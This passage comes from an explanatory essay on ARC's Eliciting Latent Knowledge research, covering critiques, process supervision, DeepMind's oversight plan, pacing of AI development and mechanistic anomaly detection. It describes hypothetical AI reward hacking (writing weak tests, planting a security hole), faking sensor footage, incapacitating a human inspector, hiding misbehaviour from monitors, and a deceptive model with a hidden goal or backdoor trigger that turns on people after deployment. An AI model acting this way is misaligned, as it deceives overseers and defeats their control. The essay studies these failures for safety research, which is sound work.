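Soares also observes that a truthful AI would still have to be made corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. ARC's plan would use truthful answers to build a better reward, so making the AI corrigible this way would still depend on whether the trained AI pursues what the reward describes.

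### Shimi on facts the predictor stops tracking

An honest reporter can still give a false answer if the predictor doesn't know the true one. Adam Shimi's *Is ELK enough?* (2022), based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes predictors that, for good reason, don't know where the diamond is.

Suppose a plan permanently replaces the input to every sensor with what the sensors would have recorded if the vault had done nothing. The real diamond can then no longer affect any observation, so an efficient predictor could stop tracking it and use the same variable for the imaginary diamond in the false footage. A direct translator would read that variable and answer "yes" to "Is the diamond in the vault?", whatever had happened to the real diamond.

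The owner could ask whether the plan tampers with the sensors. The predictor must know that it does, because otherwise it couldn't safely ignore the real diamond. Shimi then imagines a plan that builds a new AI, smarter than the predictor, to make sure the footage looks normal. The predictor can't tell how the new AI will do this, just as someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them, so it may not know whether the new AI will tamper with the sensors.

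| Plan | "Is the diamond in the vault?" | "Does the plan tamper with the sensors?" | "Does it build an AI that could tamper?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent false footage, diamond safe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Permanent false footage, diamond stolen | Yes | Yes | No |
| New AI controls the footage | Yes | Perhaps no | Yes |

In both cases, the owner could discover the danger by asking the right question, but would have to think of that question. Shimi doesn't claim that such predictors are likely, and neither case shows that the problem is impossible to solve. The worry is that there may be many more such cases, so even a full solution to ELK wouldn't guarantee a correct answer about a simple physical fact.

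One reply in the discussion that followed was that ELK is only meant to reveal what the AI knows, and that an AI can't use information it doesn't have to betray anyone. This holds if a single model does everything, but if a separate planner chooses the plans, it may know things that the predictor doesn't, which brings back the problem of informed oversight. One remedy is for the planner, predictor and reporter to share most of their computation, so that the reporter can use what the planner knows. Shimi accepted that the examples wouldn't really apply to such a system, and that they show a difficulty for ELK when developers can't access the planner.

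ARC had partly allowed for this. In its basic example, the planner is a brute-force search with no knowledge of its own, and Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that they would want ELK for any learned planner as well. But brute force doesn't remove the lazy predictor problem, because a search through enough plans could find one that permanently fakes the footage while no part of the system has any knowledge of what happened to the diamond. A cautious owner could insist on evidence that the predictor is still tracking the diamond, and reject any plan after which the footage no longer depends on what happens in the room.

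### Flint and Miles on where the values come from

Flint and Miles raised a different doubt in 2022, about whether a reliable translator could exist. They considered a method that learns from a limited set of easy cases, never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Although these conditions sound modest, developers can apply the method repeatedly. They add the newly answered cases to the easy set, train another predictor and reporter, and extend the set further. Because no "yes" is wrong, mistakes don't accumulate. If developers can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the next extension, the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly. Flint and Miles don't prove that it would reach that point. With infinitely many cases, the gains might shrink each time and never cover them all.

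They find the end point suspicious because people use their values when they extend a concept to unfamiliar cases. At a paragliding event with separate rules for licensed and unlicensed pilots, a very experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence. The organizers could sensibly have put this pilot in either group, and the choice depended on the purpose of the distinction. A method that extended every concept correctly would have to account for such purposes. But developers trained it only on factual questions with plain answers, so it is unclear how it would have learned what people care about.

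The natural reply is to restrict the reporter to narrow questions, as ARC does. The reporter can then leave cases like the foreign pilot undecided, and the vault's owner can choose plans in which the diamond is unambiguously safe. Critics of the argument add that it begins with questions that have objective answers and ends with questions that don't, so its surprising conclusion may come from this change.

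Flint and Miles answer that a reporter must then know when to stop, which also depends on human values. Suppose surgery turns every molecule in a dog's body into its mirror image. The dog seems healthy, but it can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. Doing the same to a diamond makes no difference that its owner would care about. The reporter seems to need some idea of what people want from dogs and diamonds to know that "healthy" no longer applies to the dog while "in the vault" still applies to the diamond.

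They had no formal proof of impossibility and expected that parts of the argument might turn out to be mistaken. The argument is strongest against a method that promises never to mislead anyone about any concept. ARC needs a weaker guarantee, because its plan scores whole futures and doesn't rely on a single word. The dog's owner doesn't need to know about mirror-image molecules to ask whether the dog will be alive next week, and a predictor that models the surgery correctly will predict that it won't be. A harm that takes fifty years to appear is harder to catch this way, because a person who scores one day at a time would have to rely on a long series of later selves to notice it and object.

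## Alignment plans that try to do without a general solution

ARC had no way to train a reporter that met its own standard, and even a perfect one would leave parts of alignment unsolved. Many researchers would therefore prefer a plan that doesn't need one. ARC's case that every plan runs into ELK depends on four premises:

- AI systems choose actions by how good the predicted results look.
- People can't follow how those actions work.
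- Safety measures may add only a little to the cost of a system.
- A method has to work whatever form the trained model's reasoning takes.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that developers could avoid the danger by not building systems like the SmartVault. But they worry that such systems may be very effective, and if so, somebody will probably deploy one despite the risks.

### Judging the steps instead of the result

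In process supervision, developers give an AI feedback on each step it takes instead of a single reward at the end. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan, lists it as an option for long tasks. A separate example in the paper suggests why it might help. An AI that writes software is rewarded each time one of its changes goes into the product. It learns to write mediocre tests that are easy to pass and to take shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. When the developers give it more freedom, it submits a change containing a security hole, which later lets it release unreviewed code.

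The AI gains from planting the hole because the rewards for later releases also reinforce the earlier step. If a reviewer instead scores each change when it is submitted, and later events don't affect the score, the AI gets no extra reward for planting the hole, though the reviewer may still miss it. The SmartVault's owner could do something similar by having an AI propose actions one at a time for a person to approve, instead of searching for the best-looking video. The AI might still know things it doesn't report, but the system would no longer search for plans that exploit people's ignorance.

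Developers could easily lose this protection if they scored each step by how often it leads to a good-looking result, because that is simple to automate. Misleading results would then affect training again. Dropping the explicit search isn't enough either, as Christiano and colleagues note that their problem carries over almost unchanged to agents that learn directly from rewards without predicting any video.

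The main drawback is that people can reward only the steps whose value they recognize. Shah and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Someone who scored its moves one by one would probably mark down some of the best. They write that limiting how widely an AI explores during training has a similar drawback, because it can prevent cheating but also rules out some creative solutions.

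Process supervision avoids ELK when people can judge each step of the work, as with ordinary software changes. If the steps are too unfamiliar to judge, a reviewer would need to know what the AI expects to happen next, and getting the AI to report that truthfully is the ELK problem again.

Developers could also restrict opaque networks to narrow subjects, such as how transistors behave, and keep the overall picture of the world in terms humans understand. Christiano and colleagues mention this idea in a footnote but set it aside because it raises difficult questions about how the narrow models would fit together and how narrow they must be to be safe. They also want a method for the case where AI systems can quickly build broad models of the world that are extremely useful but incomprehensible to humans. In that case, a developer who used only narrow models would lose business to one who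 didn't.

### Adding sensors

The SmartVault's owner could also try to make every theft visible by adding sensors. Suppose a randomly chosen action sequence has a 10% chance of fooling a given sensor. If the sensors fail independently, only one sequence in ten billion fools all ten of them. But the vault searches for sequences with good predicted results, rather than choosing one at random. A search through a trillion sequences would find about 100 that fool every sensor, and their predicted results would look as good as real success.

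Sensors also tend to share weaknesses. If all ten send their readings through one computer, and one sequence in a million corrupts that computer, the same search would find about a million ways to fake all ten readings at once.

A sensor stays independent only while the AI can't reach it. This applies even to a person who visits the vault and writes a report, who might seem to be the most independent sensor. Christiano and colleagues' main worry about such a visit is that the vault, probably acting with other AI systems, incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself. This is far-fetched for a security system today.

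A better version of the plan keeps some sensors secret. The search uses only the camera, so it doesn't select plans for fooling the hidden sensors, which the owner checks after the vault has acted. But if the owner keeps retraining the system until it passes this check, the retraining selects for any system that passes, including one that fools the hidden sensors. Shah and colleagues have a similar concern that using a monitor's verdicts in training could lead an AI to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. The check also comes too late to prevent permanent harm.

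Extra sensors postpone the need to solve ELK. Christiano and colleagues call the success of extra sensors "at best an empirical contingency". The same is true of most engineering safety margins, and ten sensors may be plenty for a vault run by a fairly weak AI. But the owner gets no warning when ten stop being enough, because the vault still appears secure after a theft that fools them all.

### Handing the problem to weaker AI

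Christiano and colleagues observed in 2021 that people who were optimistic about alignment in practice seemed to believe either that ELK would be easy, for instance because honesty learned on easy questions would generalize, or that it would become a problem only for superintelligent systems. The second group hoped that weaker systems supervised by debate would help solve alignment first. Interpretability might reduce the risk that these weaker systems were deceptive. Nobody the researchers had spoken to thought both that ELK would be a real problem and that people could safely leave it unsolved forever.

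Plans to delegate alignment research to weaker AI explicitly postpone solving ELK. They require a period when AI systems are good enough to do this research but people can still check their work. The debate safety case described earlier has similar limits, since it assumes an AI only slightly better than humans.

Checking this work could itself require eliciting what an AI knows. Suppose an AI proposes a way to train honest reporters. Researchers can read the code and repeat the experiments, but the experiments can only use questions whose answers somebody knows. If the AI's training rewarded convincing proposals, it may know of a case where the method fails and not mention it. The researchers would then want a truthful answer when they ask whether it knows of any such case.

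This is probably easier than asking about the diamond, because people or a rival AI can criticize a written argument, and software can check a formal proof. But neither method helps much when a proposal rests on an untested claim about what larger networks will learn.

Laboratories differ in how much they rely on delegating alignment research to AI. Shah and colleagues, citing OpenAI's 2022 plan, describe automating this research as OpenAI's focus. They themselves see automation as a way to speed up the research rather than as the main goal. They accept, however, that AI may have to take over more safety work if it speeds up its own development, because people would have little time to react to new problems.

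ARC sees the prospect of delegating alignment research to AI systems as a reason to start on the theory early. These systems may be much better at some parts of the research than others and need close supervision. People who have already worked on the problem would know better whether the task is feasible and how to hand it over.

### Google DeepMind's version of the goal

Google DeepMind's plan aims for something close to ELK without adopting ARC's standard. Shah and colleagues call a model's behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" (reasons present in the model or its training process) that the designers wouldn't endorse. If a model jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, that is a mistake, not misalignment. A reason can count as intrinsic even if the model can't put it into words, as long as someone could train a probe to predict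 it from the model's internal state.

They then define informed oversight as the principle that overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and always judged correctly whether to endorse it. Their practical target, amplified oversight, is less ambitious. For one input and output at a time, it aims for human feedback as good as the person would give if they understood all the AI's reasons and could reflect on them without limit.

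The full principle is more demanding than ELK. "Everything" includes habits that training has built into the model, which Shah and colleagues compare to a person's unconscious biases, while ARC wants truthful answers only to plain questions. Amplified oversight is less demanding in one respect, because it requires a sound verdict on an output rather than a reporter that can answer any question. If one copy of the model points out a flaw in another copy's work, a person can give the work a lower score without learning anything else the model knows.

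The two goals coincide when a reason is hard to put into words. Shah and colleagues accept that a model may act on statistical patterns, or on concepts with no short description in ordinary language. They write that amplified oversight should take such reasons into account, but they don't explain how. ARC's argument against debate depends on this case.

Their example of a plan with harmful side effects has the same gap. An overseer asks the AI to describe the main side effects, and the AI either answers honestly or decides to hide them, a decision that "would appear in its cognition". That helps only if the overseer can read the cognition. A probe that detects the decision may exist, but developers would have to find it without labels from somebody who already knows the answer.

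*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) is a mathematical study of feedback from people who may misunderstand what an AI is doing. It suggests that one way to get accurate feedback is to give the person a translation from the model's internal features into human ones, an approach it describes as roughly in the spirit of ELK.

Shah and colleagues discuss ARC's report under the heading of "sidestepping" better oversight, alongside training strong models on weak labels. They read ARC as suggesting that developers may need a regularizer in addition to better human feedback. They plan to focus on debate because they are more hopeful about improving feedback than about controlling how models generalize.

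So the DeepMind plan needs ELK under another name for any model whose reasons nobody can explain to the overseers. It postpones this need by covering only systems about as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to future work. It also includes security measures in case training fails. But long before an AI is superintelligent, it can know things in one field that nobody can explain. Shah and colleagues note that AlphaFold already has an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's, and ARC used protein folding as its example when arguing that explaining may take much more work than learning.

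### How much delay developers accept

ARC requires that safety take little extra time or money because of how it expects competing developers to behave, not because of a fact about neural networks. If laws or agreements made all developers wait, slower methods would become practical, including using AI helpers to explain what a model has learned.

The earlier example, in which a predictor learns 100 tricks unknown to humans, gives a rough idea of the time involved. Suppose training takes 12 weeks, and the developers then use the same computers to explain tricks for as long as they are willing to delay the system.

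| Delay | Tricks explained if explaining costs the same as learning | If it costs 10 times as much | If it costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 weeks | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| 90 days | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 year | 100 | 43 | 4 |
| 2 years | 100 | 86 | 8 |

Explaining all 100 would take 12 weeks, about two years and four months, or 23 years. A developer willing to wait two years might be able to do without ELK if explanation takes ten times as long as learning, but not if it takes a hundred times as long.

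Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given some of the clearest evidence of what a leading developer will accept. In September 2026, he argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, he proposed legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

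Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei says the main purpose is to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway.

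Even if the delay is real, it may barely affect when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026) reports this figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thinks it is slightly too low.

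Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effects of both periods. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

| Waiting period, if developers keep to it throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
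|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

All these figures depend on the same model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses how uncertain they are. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

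Amodei hoped in September that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would provide nearly that much time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even allowing for companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

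Single companies have therefore accepted delays of weeks, much as one would expect from ARC's requirement. Their employees give the same explanation as ARC. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly called for predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down" in comments to Fortune (2026).

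If such an agreement gave developers several years, ARC's limit on overhead would matter much less, and developers could fully explain some models before anyone relied on them. They would also have to stop training better predictors in the meantime, or the amount left to explain would keep growing.

### Whether to plan for the worst case

ARC's worst-case standard is meant both to guard against late surprises and to speed up research, since testing a strategy on paper takes far less time than building it. It also lets Christiano and colleagues study failures that current models are too weak to show. They think a method that works in every case might even be easier to find than one that only works in practice, because the standard rules out so many ideas that researchers know where to look.

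They share some of many machine learning researchers' doubts about theory, especially that it offers few ways to find out you are wrong. They answer that the game of proposing and breaking strategies provides this feedback, because the players can always ask each other to be more precise.

Shah and colleagues make the opposite choice, preferring methods that developers can apply to current systems at short notice, even if these have "rough edges". They write that some approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. They think AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers put in more computation and research effort. They therefore expect developers to be able to test their methods as they go and prepare for the next few increases in scale, without needing a method that works for arbitrarily capable AI.

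A critic can go further and argue that developers should rank methods by how much they reduce risk, which ARC's game doesn't measure. Suppose the next system has a 20% chance of deceiving its overseers with disastrous results. One method prevents 90% of those disasters and another prevents 30%, but each has a known counterexample, so both fail under ARC's rules. A laboratory about to release the system would still cut the risk to 2% with the first method, and only to 14% with the second. If worst-case research had a 10% chance of producing a perfect method in time, it would lower the expected risk only to 18%.

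ARC's best reply is that nobody knows whether the 90% figure is right. Developers would have to estimate it from systems weak enough for people to check, and a method that depends on people spotting tricks might prevent 90% of disasters with one generation of systems and almost none two generations later. Smooth progress could let developers notice the decline, but only if the failures are visible and there is time to respond. Shah and colleagues themselves expect that automated research could lead to several increases in scale within a short period.

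The worst-case standard seems better suited to choosing research problems than to choosing safeguards for a system somebody is about to release. A laboratory with nothing better should use the 90% method, and a counterexample to that method is still valuable because it describes a specific failure to test for. Christiano and colleagues likewise expected the best practical attempt at ELK to include many of their own failed strategies, and hoped that having several ready would let developers adapt quickly if experiments showed existing methods failing.

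## How the argument changed ARC's own research

ARC has used its worst-case standard mainly to choose what to work on, and its choice has changed several times. Christiano moved from amplification to ELK because obstacles remain even when amplification works as intended. After ARC found a counterexample to each of its penalties on dishonest reporters, its favourite remaining idea was to judge a reporter by the reason its answers are consistent.

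This might expose even the reporter that anticipates consistency checks. An honest reporter's answers fit together because they describe the same events, but this reporter makes its answers fit by hiding suspicious patterns.

By late 2022, ARC was working almost entirely on a version of this idea that no longer needed a reporter. ARC describes this version in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

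### Testing whether the usual explanation still holds

The SmartVault's developers would use mechanistic anomaly detection like this:

1. They collect episodes in which the predictor forecasts footage of a safe diamond and the diamond really is safe.
2. They find an explanation of why the predictor keeps forecasting such footage.
3. When the vault considers a new plan and the forecast looks good, they test whether the same explanation accounts for it.
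4. If it doesn't, they reject the plan.

The predicted footage has a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels show a diamond, which is consistent across several cameras and looks the same from one frame to the next. ARC wants to explain this pattern using only the predictor's weights and inputs, without appealing to the fact that training matched the predictor to real footage. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same over time.

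If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies, because the atoms did not stay where they were. It fails even if the fake is an atom-for-atom copy. Normally the arrangement lasts because small disturbances can't upset it, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to produce an identical arrangement. ARC suggests we could define "nobody stole the diamond" to mean that the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason.

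With this method, developers don't have to find "diamond" among the predictor's concepts or choose between a direct translator and a human simulator. But they get only an alarm, not answers to arbitrary questions.

A real predictor would have many reasons to forecast a safe diamond, and a few training episodes might involve tampering. ARC therefore sets an allowance larger than the share of episodes that could involve tampering. Any set of reasons that explains the forecast in all but that share of episodes might be the complete set of good reasons, so a plan passes only if every such set also explains the forecast of a safe diamond under that plan. The table uses an allowance of 0.1%.

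| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of training cases (invented) | Could a set of good reasons omit it? | New plan that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | No | Accept |
| A guard stops the thief | 9.95% | No | Accept |
| The vault uses a clever defence | 0.04% | Yes | Reject |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.01% | Yes | Reject |

The method catches the tampering but also rejects the clever defence. ARC thought it could manage false alarms about reasons that were rare in training, for example by cleaning the training data so that the allowance could be smaller. It worried more about defences that never occurred in training, because these look as abnormal as tampering, and the owner built the vault to produce them.

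A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. On an ordinary day or after a clever defence, the camera and the plate both indicate a diamond because it really is there, whereas after a robbery they do so because the robber faked both readings. ARC hoped to test whether the two readings still had their usual common cause, but put this on hold until it knew what form explanations would take.

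David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans, examined a related proposal in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). Developers could delete parts of a plan and look for contradictions between the camera images. If the plan was to tamper with the cameras, deleting half of it may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Deleting half of an honest defence may let the thief get the diamond, but the camera images will still be consistent.

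Matolcsi likes the idea but gives cases where it fails. An AI could hire people to do all the tampering, and carrying out half of that plan might produce no contradiction. Or a robber might attack the cameras while the vault honestly defends them. Carrying out half of the defence would then leave some cameras under the robber's control, and the honest plan would look like tampering. ARC had no answer to the robber case.

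### From tampering to deception

ARC hoped that the same method would catch an AI that behaves well only during training. Suppose a model trained to predict videos has a hidden goal of maximizing the number of paperclips. During training it predicts accurately, because it expects developers to replace it otherwise. After deployment it gives false predictions that help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the model produce both kinds of prediction, but for different reasons. In training, the predictions vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. During the rebellion, they vary with what helps the robots.

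If the method flags the first false prediction, developers can shut the model down and retrain it on that case. ARC notes that this isn't enough if a brief shutdown would be disastrous, or if people can't judge the case even after the method flags it.

Detecting deception is in one way easier than solving ELK. A deception detector can flag everything unfamiliar for people to check, but a solution to ELK has to give correct answers about unfamiliar plans.

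Matolcsi doubts that a betrayal would look abnormal, because a scheming AI always does whatever best serves its long-term pursuit of power. It behaves well in training and turns on people later for the same reason. A narrower definition of "the same reason" would catch the betrayal but also produce more false alarms. ARC's distinction between a fixed decision to be honest and a changing one is a reasonable reply, but it's hard to judge without an algorithm that draws the distinction.

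ARC often studied an easier case, in which developers trust a slow model and want to know, without running it, when a fast, untrusted model would disagree with it. Matolcsi thinks this may be hopeless too. A strong chess network often picks the same move as a program that searches every possible continuation, but it is hard to see which of the network's neurons would correspond to parts of that search.

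One advantage of the new approach was that researchers could start testing their ideas straight away, since ARC believed that existing models posed hard anomaly detection problems but no hard instances of ELK. One proposed test is to plant a "backdoor" in a network, so that certain inputs trigger unusual behaviour, and see whether a method recognizes those inputs. Another uses two sensors in the Game of Life, 50 cells apart both across and down. In training, whenever the second sensor fires 200 steps after the first, it is because a glider has travelled between them. The method has to notice when two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing by coincidence.

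### What a heuristic explanation is

All of this depends on a definition of "explanation". A proof would be ideal, but ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove that a complex predictor will keep forecasting a diamond. It looked instead for a weaker standard in how mathematicians reason about statements they can't prove.

The presumption of independence means treating two things as unrelated until somebody points out a connection. For example, it can be used to estimate the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Primes become rarer at a known rate, and near a million about one number in 14 is prime. If a number being prime had no bearing on whether the number two places later is prime, there would be about 6,250 such pairs below a million.

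In this case there are several connections:

- If a number is odd, so is the number two places later. This doubles the estimate to about 12,500.
- Each number has a 2 in 3 chance of not being a multiple of 3. Independence would give a 4 in 9 chance that neither is, but the real chance is 3 in 9. This lowers the estimate to about 9,370.
- Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring it to about 8,250.

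The true number is 8,169. None of this is a proof, and someone could always find another connection, but each correction identifies a piece of structure and how much it matters.

A heuristic explanation of a neural network would start with an estimate that treats the neurons' activities as unrelated, then add the connections that make this estimate wrong. In cumulant propagation, the version ARC has developed furthest, an algorithm starts with statistics about the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and works out the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn.

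According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network, because an algorithm will use it and people don't have to understand it. Researchers therefore don't have to choose between rival interpretations of the network, at least until they want to ask about something in human terms.

The approach works only if there is always a connection to find. ARC assumes there is and calls this the no-coincidence principle, a term also used by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. According to the principle, if a network does something that would be extremely unlikely under a good heuristic estimate, some structure must account for it, and describing that structure shouldn't take much more space than describing the behaviour. Physicists and mathematicians mostly act as if this were true. But Matolcsi mentions the Hadamard conjecture, which is about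 square grids of 1s and −1s, as a worrying case. In 2025 mathematicians overwhelmingly believed the conjecture, but ARC's researchers had looked for a simple reason why it should be true and found none.

In 2022 ARC thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would prove impossible, even if they always exist. It was still optimistic about the approach, partly because the hardest known cases seemed to be ones where gradient descent couldn't learn an honest reporter even from correct labels, so every approach to ELK would fail in those cases. If finding explanations were the only remaining obstacle, ARC would have turned ELK into a purely algorithmic problem.

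### ELK becomes one of two goals

By October 2024, ARC was describing its work differently. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Jacob Hilton (2024), now ARC's vice-president of research, drew it as a diagram. AI systems that try to do what their operators want are at the top. The two goals below that are ELK and "alignment robustness", which means that a system keeps trying to do what its operators want when it meets inputs unlike its training data. Heuristic explanations are at the bottom and support both goals.

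Mechanistic anomaly detection could contribute to both goals. But the diagram also includes low probability estimation, a route to robustness that doesn't pass through ELK. According to the overview, ARC had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report.

Low probability estimation means working out how often a model will do something very rare. If developers test 10,000 inputs and see no disasters, the true rate could still be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. Searching for inputs that cause a disaster sometimes can't work. For example, a network might misbehave only when a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled version that nobody can reverse, has a particular value. Nobody may be able to find such an input, but an estimator could treat the hash as random and calculate how often that value should come up. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate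 without having seen a failure.

ARC tried this in its first experimental paper, announced in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024). The researchers estimated how often small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, would output a particular rare token (a word or piece of a word) next. The method based on heuristic explanations beat plain sampling but not methods that search for inputs that produce the token.

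In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi calls this a negative result for ARC's methods, which seems fair. Plain sampling is a weak baseline for rare events because it usually estimates their probability as zero. However, the experiment didn't test the case that motivated the research, in which nobody can find an input that triggers the event.

Matolcsi also describes a case that would probably defeat the method. An AI might behave perfectly until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody can yet factor, and then attempt a coup. Those factors are very unlikely to appear in any set of test inputs that developers can describe in advance, so even a perfect estimate of the danger would be too small to affect training. ARC accepts that it would need a more sophisticated version of the method for this case.

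ARC's usual answer to such difficulties was that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own. An AI waiting for a signal presumably has some idea of how likely the signal is. But Matolcsi argues that getting a scheming AI to reveal that probability is another instance of ELK. If so, the approach that seemed to avoid ELK still depends on it in some of the most important cases.

### Doubts about the foundation

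In a comment on Hilton's overview, Dmitry Vaintrob questioned whether heuristic explanations should be at the bottom of the diagram. He thought the question of when parts of a system are independent was worth studying, but he saw little evidence that this would show which interpretation of a network is correct or whether a network is behaving unusually. He compared ARC's diagram to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to build all of physics on cellular automata, simple programs like the Game of Life. He also wanted concrete guesses, such as which independence assumptions describe how an image network handles the texture of a cat's fur.

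Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations. He was comfortable defending only the broadest version of ARC's idea, which is that explanations should be mathematical objects rather than stories that people can follow. A story doesn't help when an AI has concepts that people have no words for, which he thought might already be true of existing models. He conceded that ARC had spent too long on specific rules that heuristic estimates should obey.

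Vaintrob answered that a method can be robust without working in every conceivable case. The most useful assumptions in physics still hold when a system changes slightly, and there may be similar facts about neural networks that training couldn't undo without somebody noticing. This is a better objection to worst-case research than the usual one, that worst cases are unlikely, because such assumptions could still support a mathematical theory. But Vaintrob could only guess what those assumptions would be for neural networks.

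In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi argued that the plan was most likely to fail because of "empirical regularities". A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because of events in the outside world, and nothing inside the network explains those events. An explanation of the model's behavior therefore has to take some facts as given. But if it is also allowed to assume that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it won't reveal the deception that developers are looking for.

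Hilton first replied that the strongest justification for the research was an intermediate goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. After more discussion, he agreed that any realistic use in alignment would have to deal with empirical regularities, because developers train realistic models on real-world data. He still expected this to be easier once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

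Christiano gave a bolder answer after he returned to ARC in 2026. A year earlier, ARC would have accepted "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact about chess. It now expects to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to take as given only facts about data from outside, preferring the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" corresponds to a tiny part of a model's parameters, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the whole model. ARC's preference for simple facts would therefore rule out taking the model's good behaviour as given.

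The new plan removes another of Matolcsi's worries, which was how to divide a limited budget for explanation between important and unimportant behaviour. ARC now wants one explanation for the whole model, with roughly as many parameters as the model itself. An estimator would use this explanation to answer typical questions, and would use more computation for more precise answers. This makes ARC's position clearer and easier to refute, but much more ambitious, as Christiano acknowledges.

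### Competing with sampling

During 2025 ARC settled on the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random testing does with the same amount of computation. Hilton's October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, describes this as a move from the rare-output experiments to theoretical work on simpler networks.

The **matching sampling principle** is the conjecture that this is always possible. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, where $c$ is a question about the network and $x$ is a random input. For every $\theta$, there should be an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than $\theta$, such that an estimator $G$ satisfies

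$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

while taking about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. The right-hand side is the squared error you would expect from averaging that many random runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator has to do as well as 10,000 samples. It has to answer many randomly chosen questions $c$ because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer to the only question.

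$G$ must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but it roughly means that $G$ never extrapolates from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose a network has $2^n$ possible inputs, a simple explanation predicts an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator gives $100/2^n$, because it counts the 100 observed outputs and keeps its estimate of 0 for the rest. To reach 1, it needs an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

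An estimator that requires a reason for good behaviour won't predict it just because a network has passed many tests. This matters because a deceptive AI also behaves well on every input that people test, although the requirement seems perverse for an ordinary network.

Explanations can greatly reduce the sampling needed to estimate a small probability when the network has a lot of structure. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, and finding this by sampling alone would take about $10^{18}$ runs. With an explanation of why they are independent, about three million runs are enough, because each condition can be estimated separately.

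The principle is only that an explanation exists. ARC therefore has a stronger version, in which a second process tracks the network's training and builds the explanation alongside it, using about as much computation as the training. This would double the cost of a system, an increase ARC calls small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. In 2021, ARC had wanted safety to add only a little to the cost.

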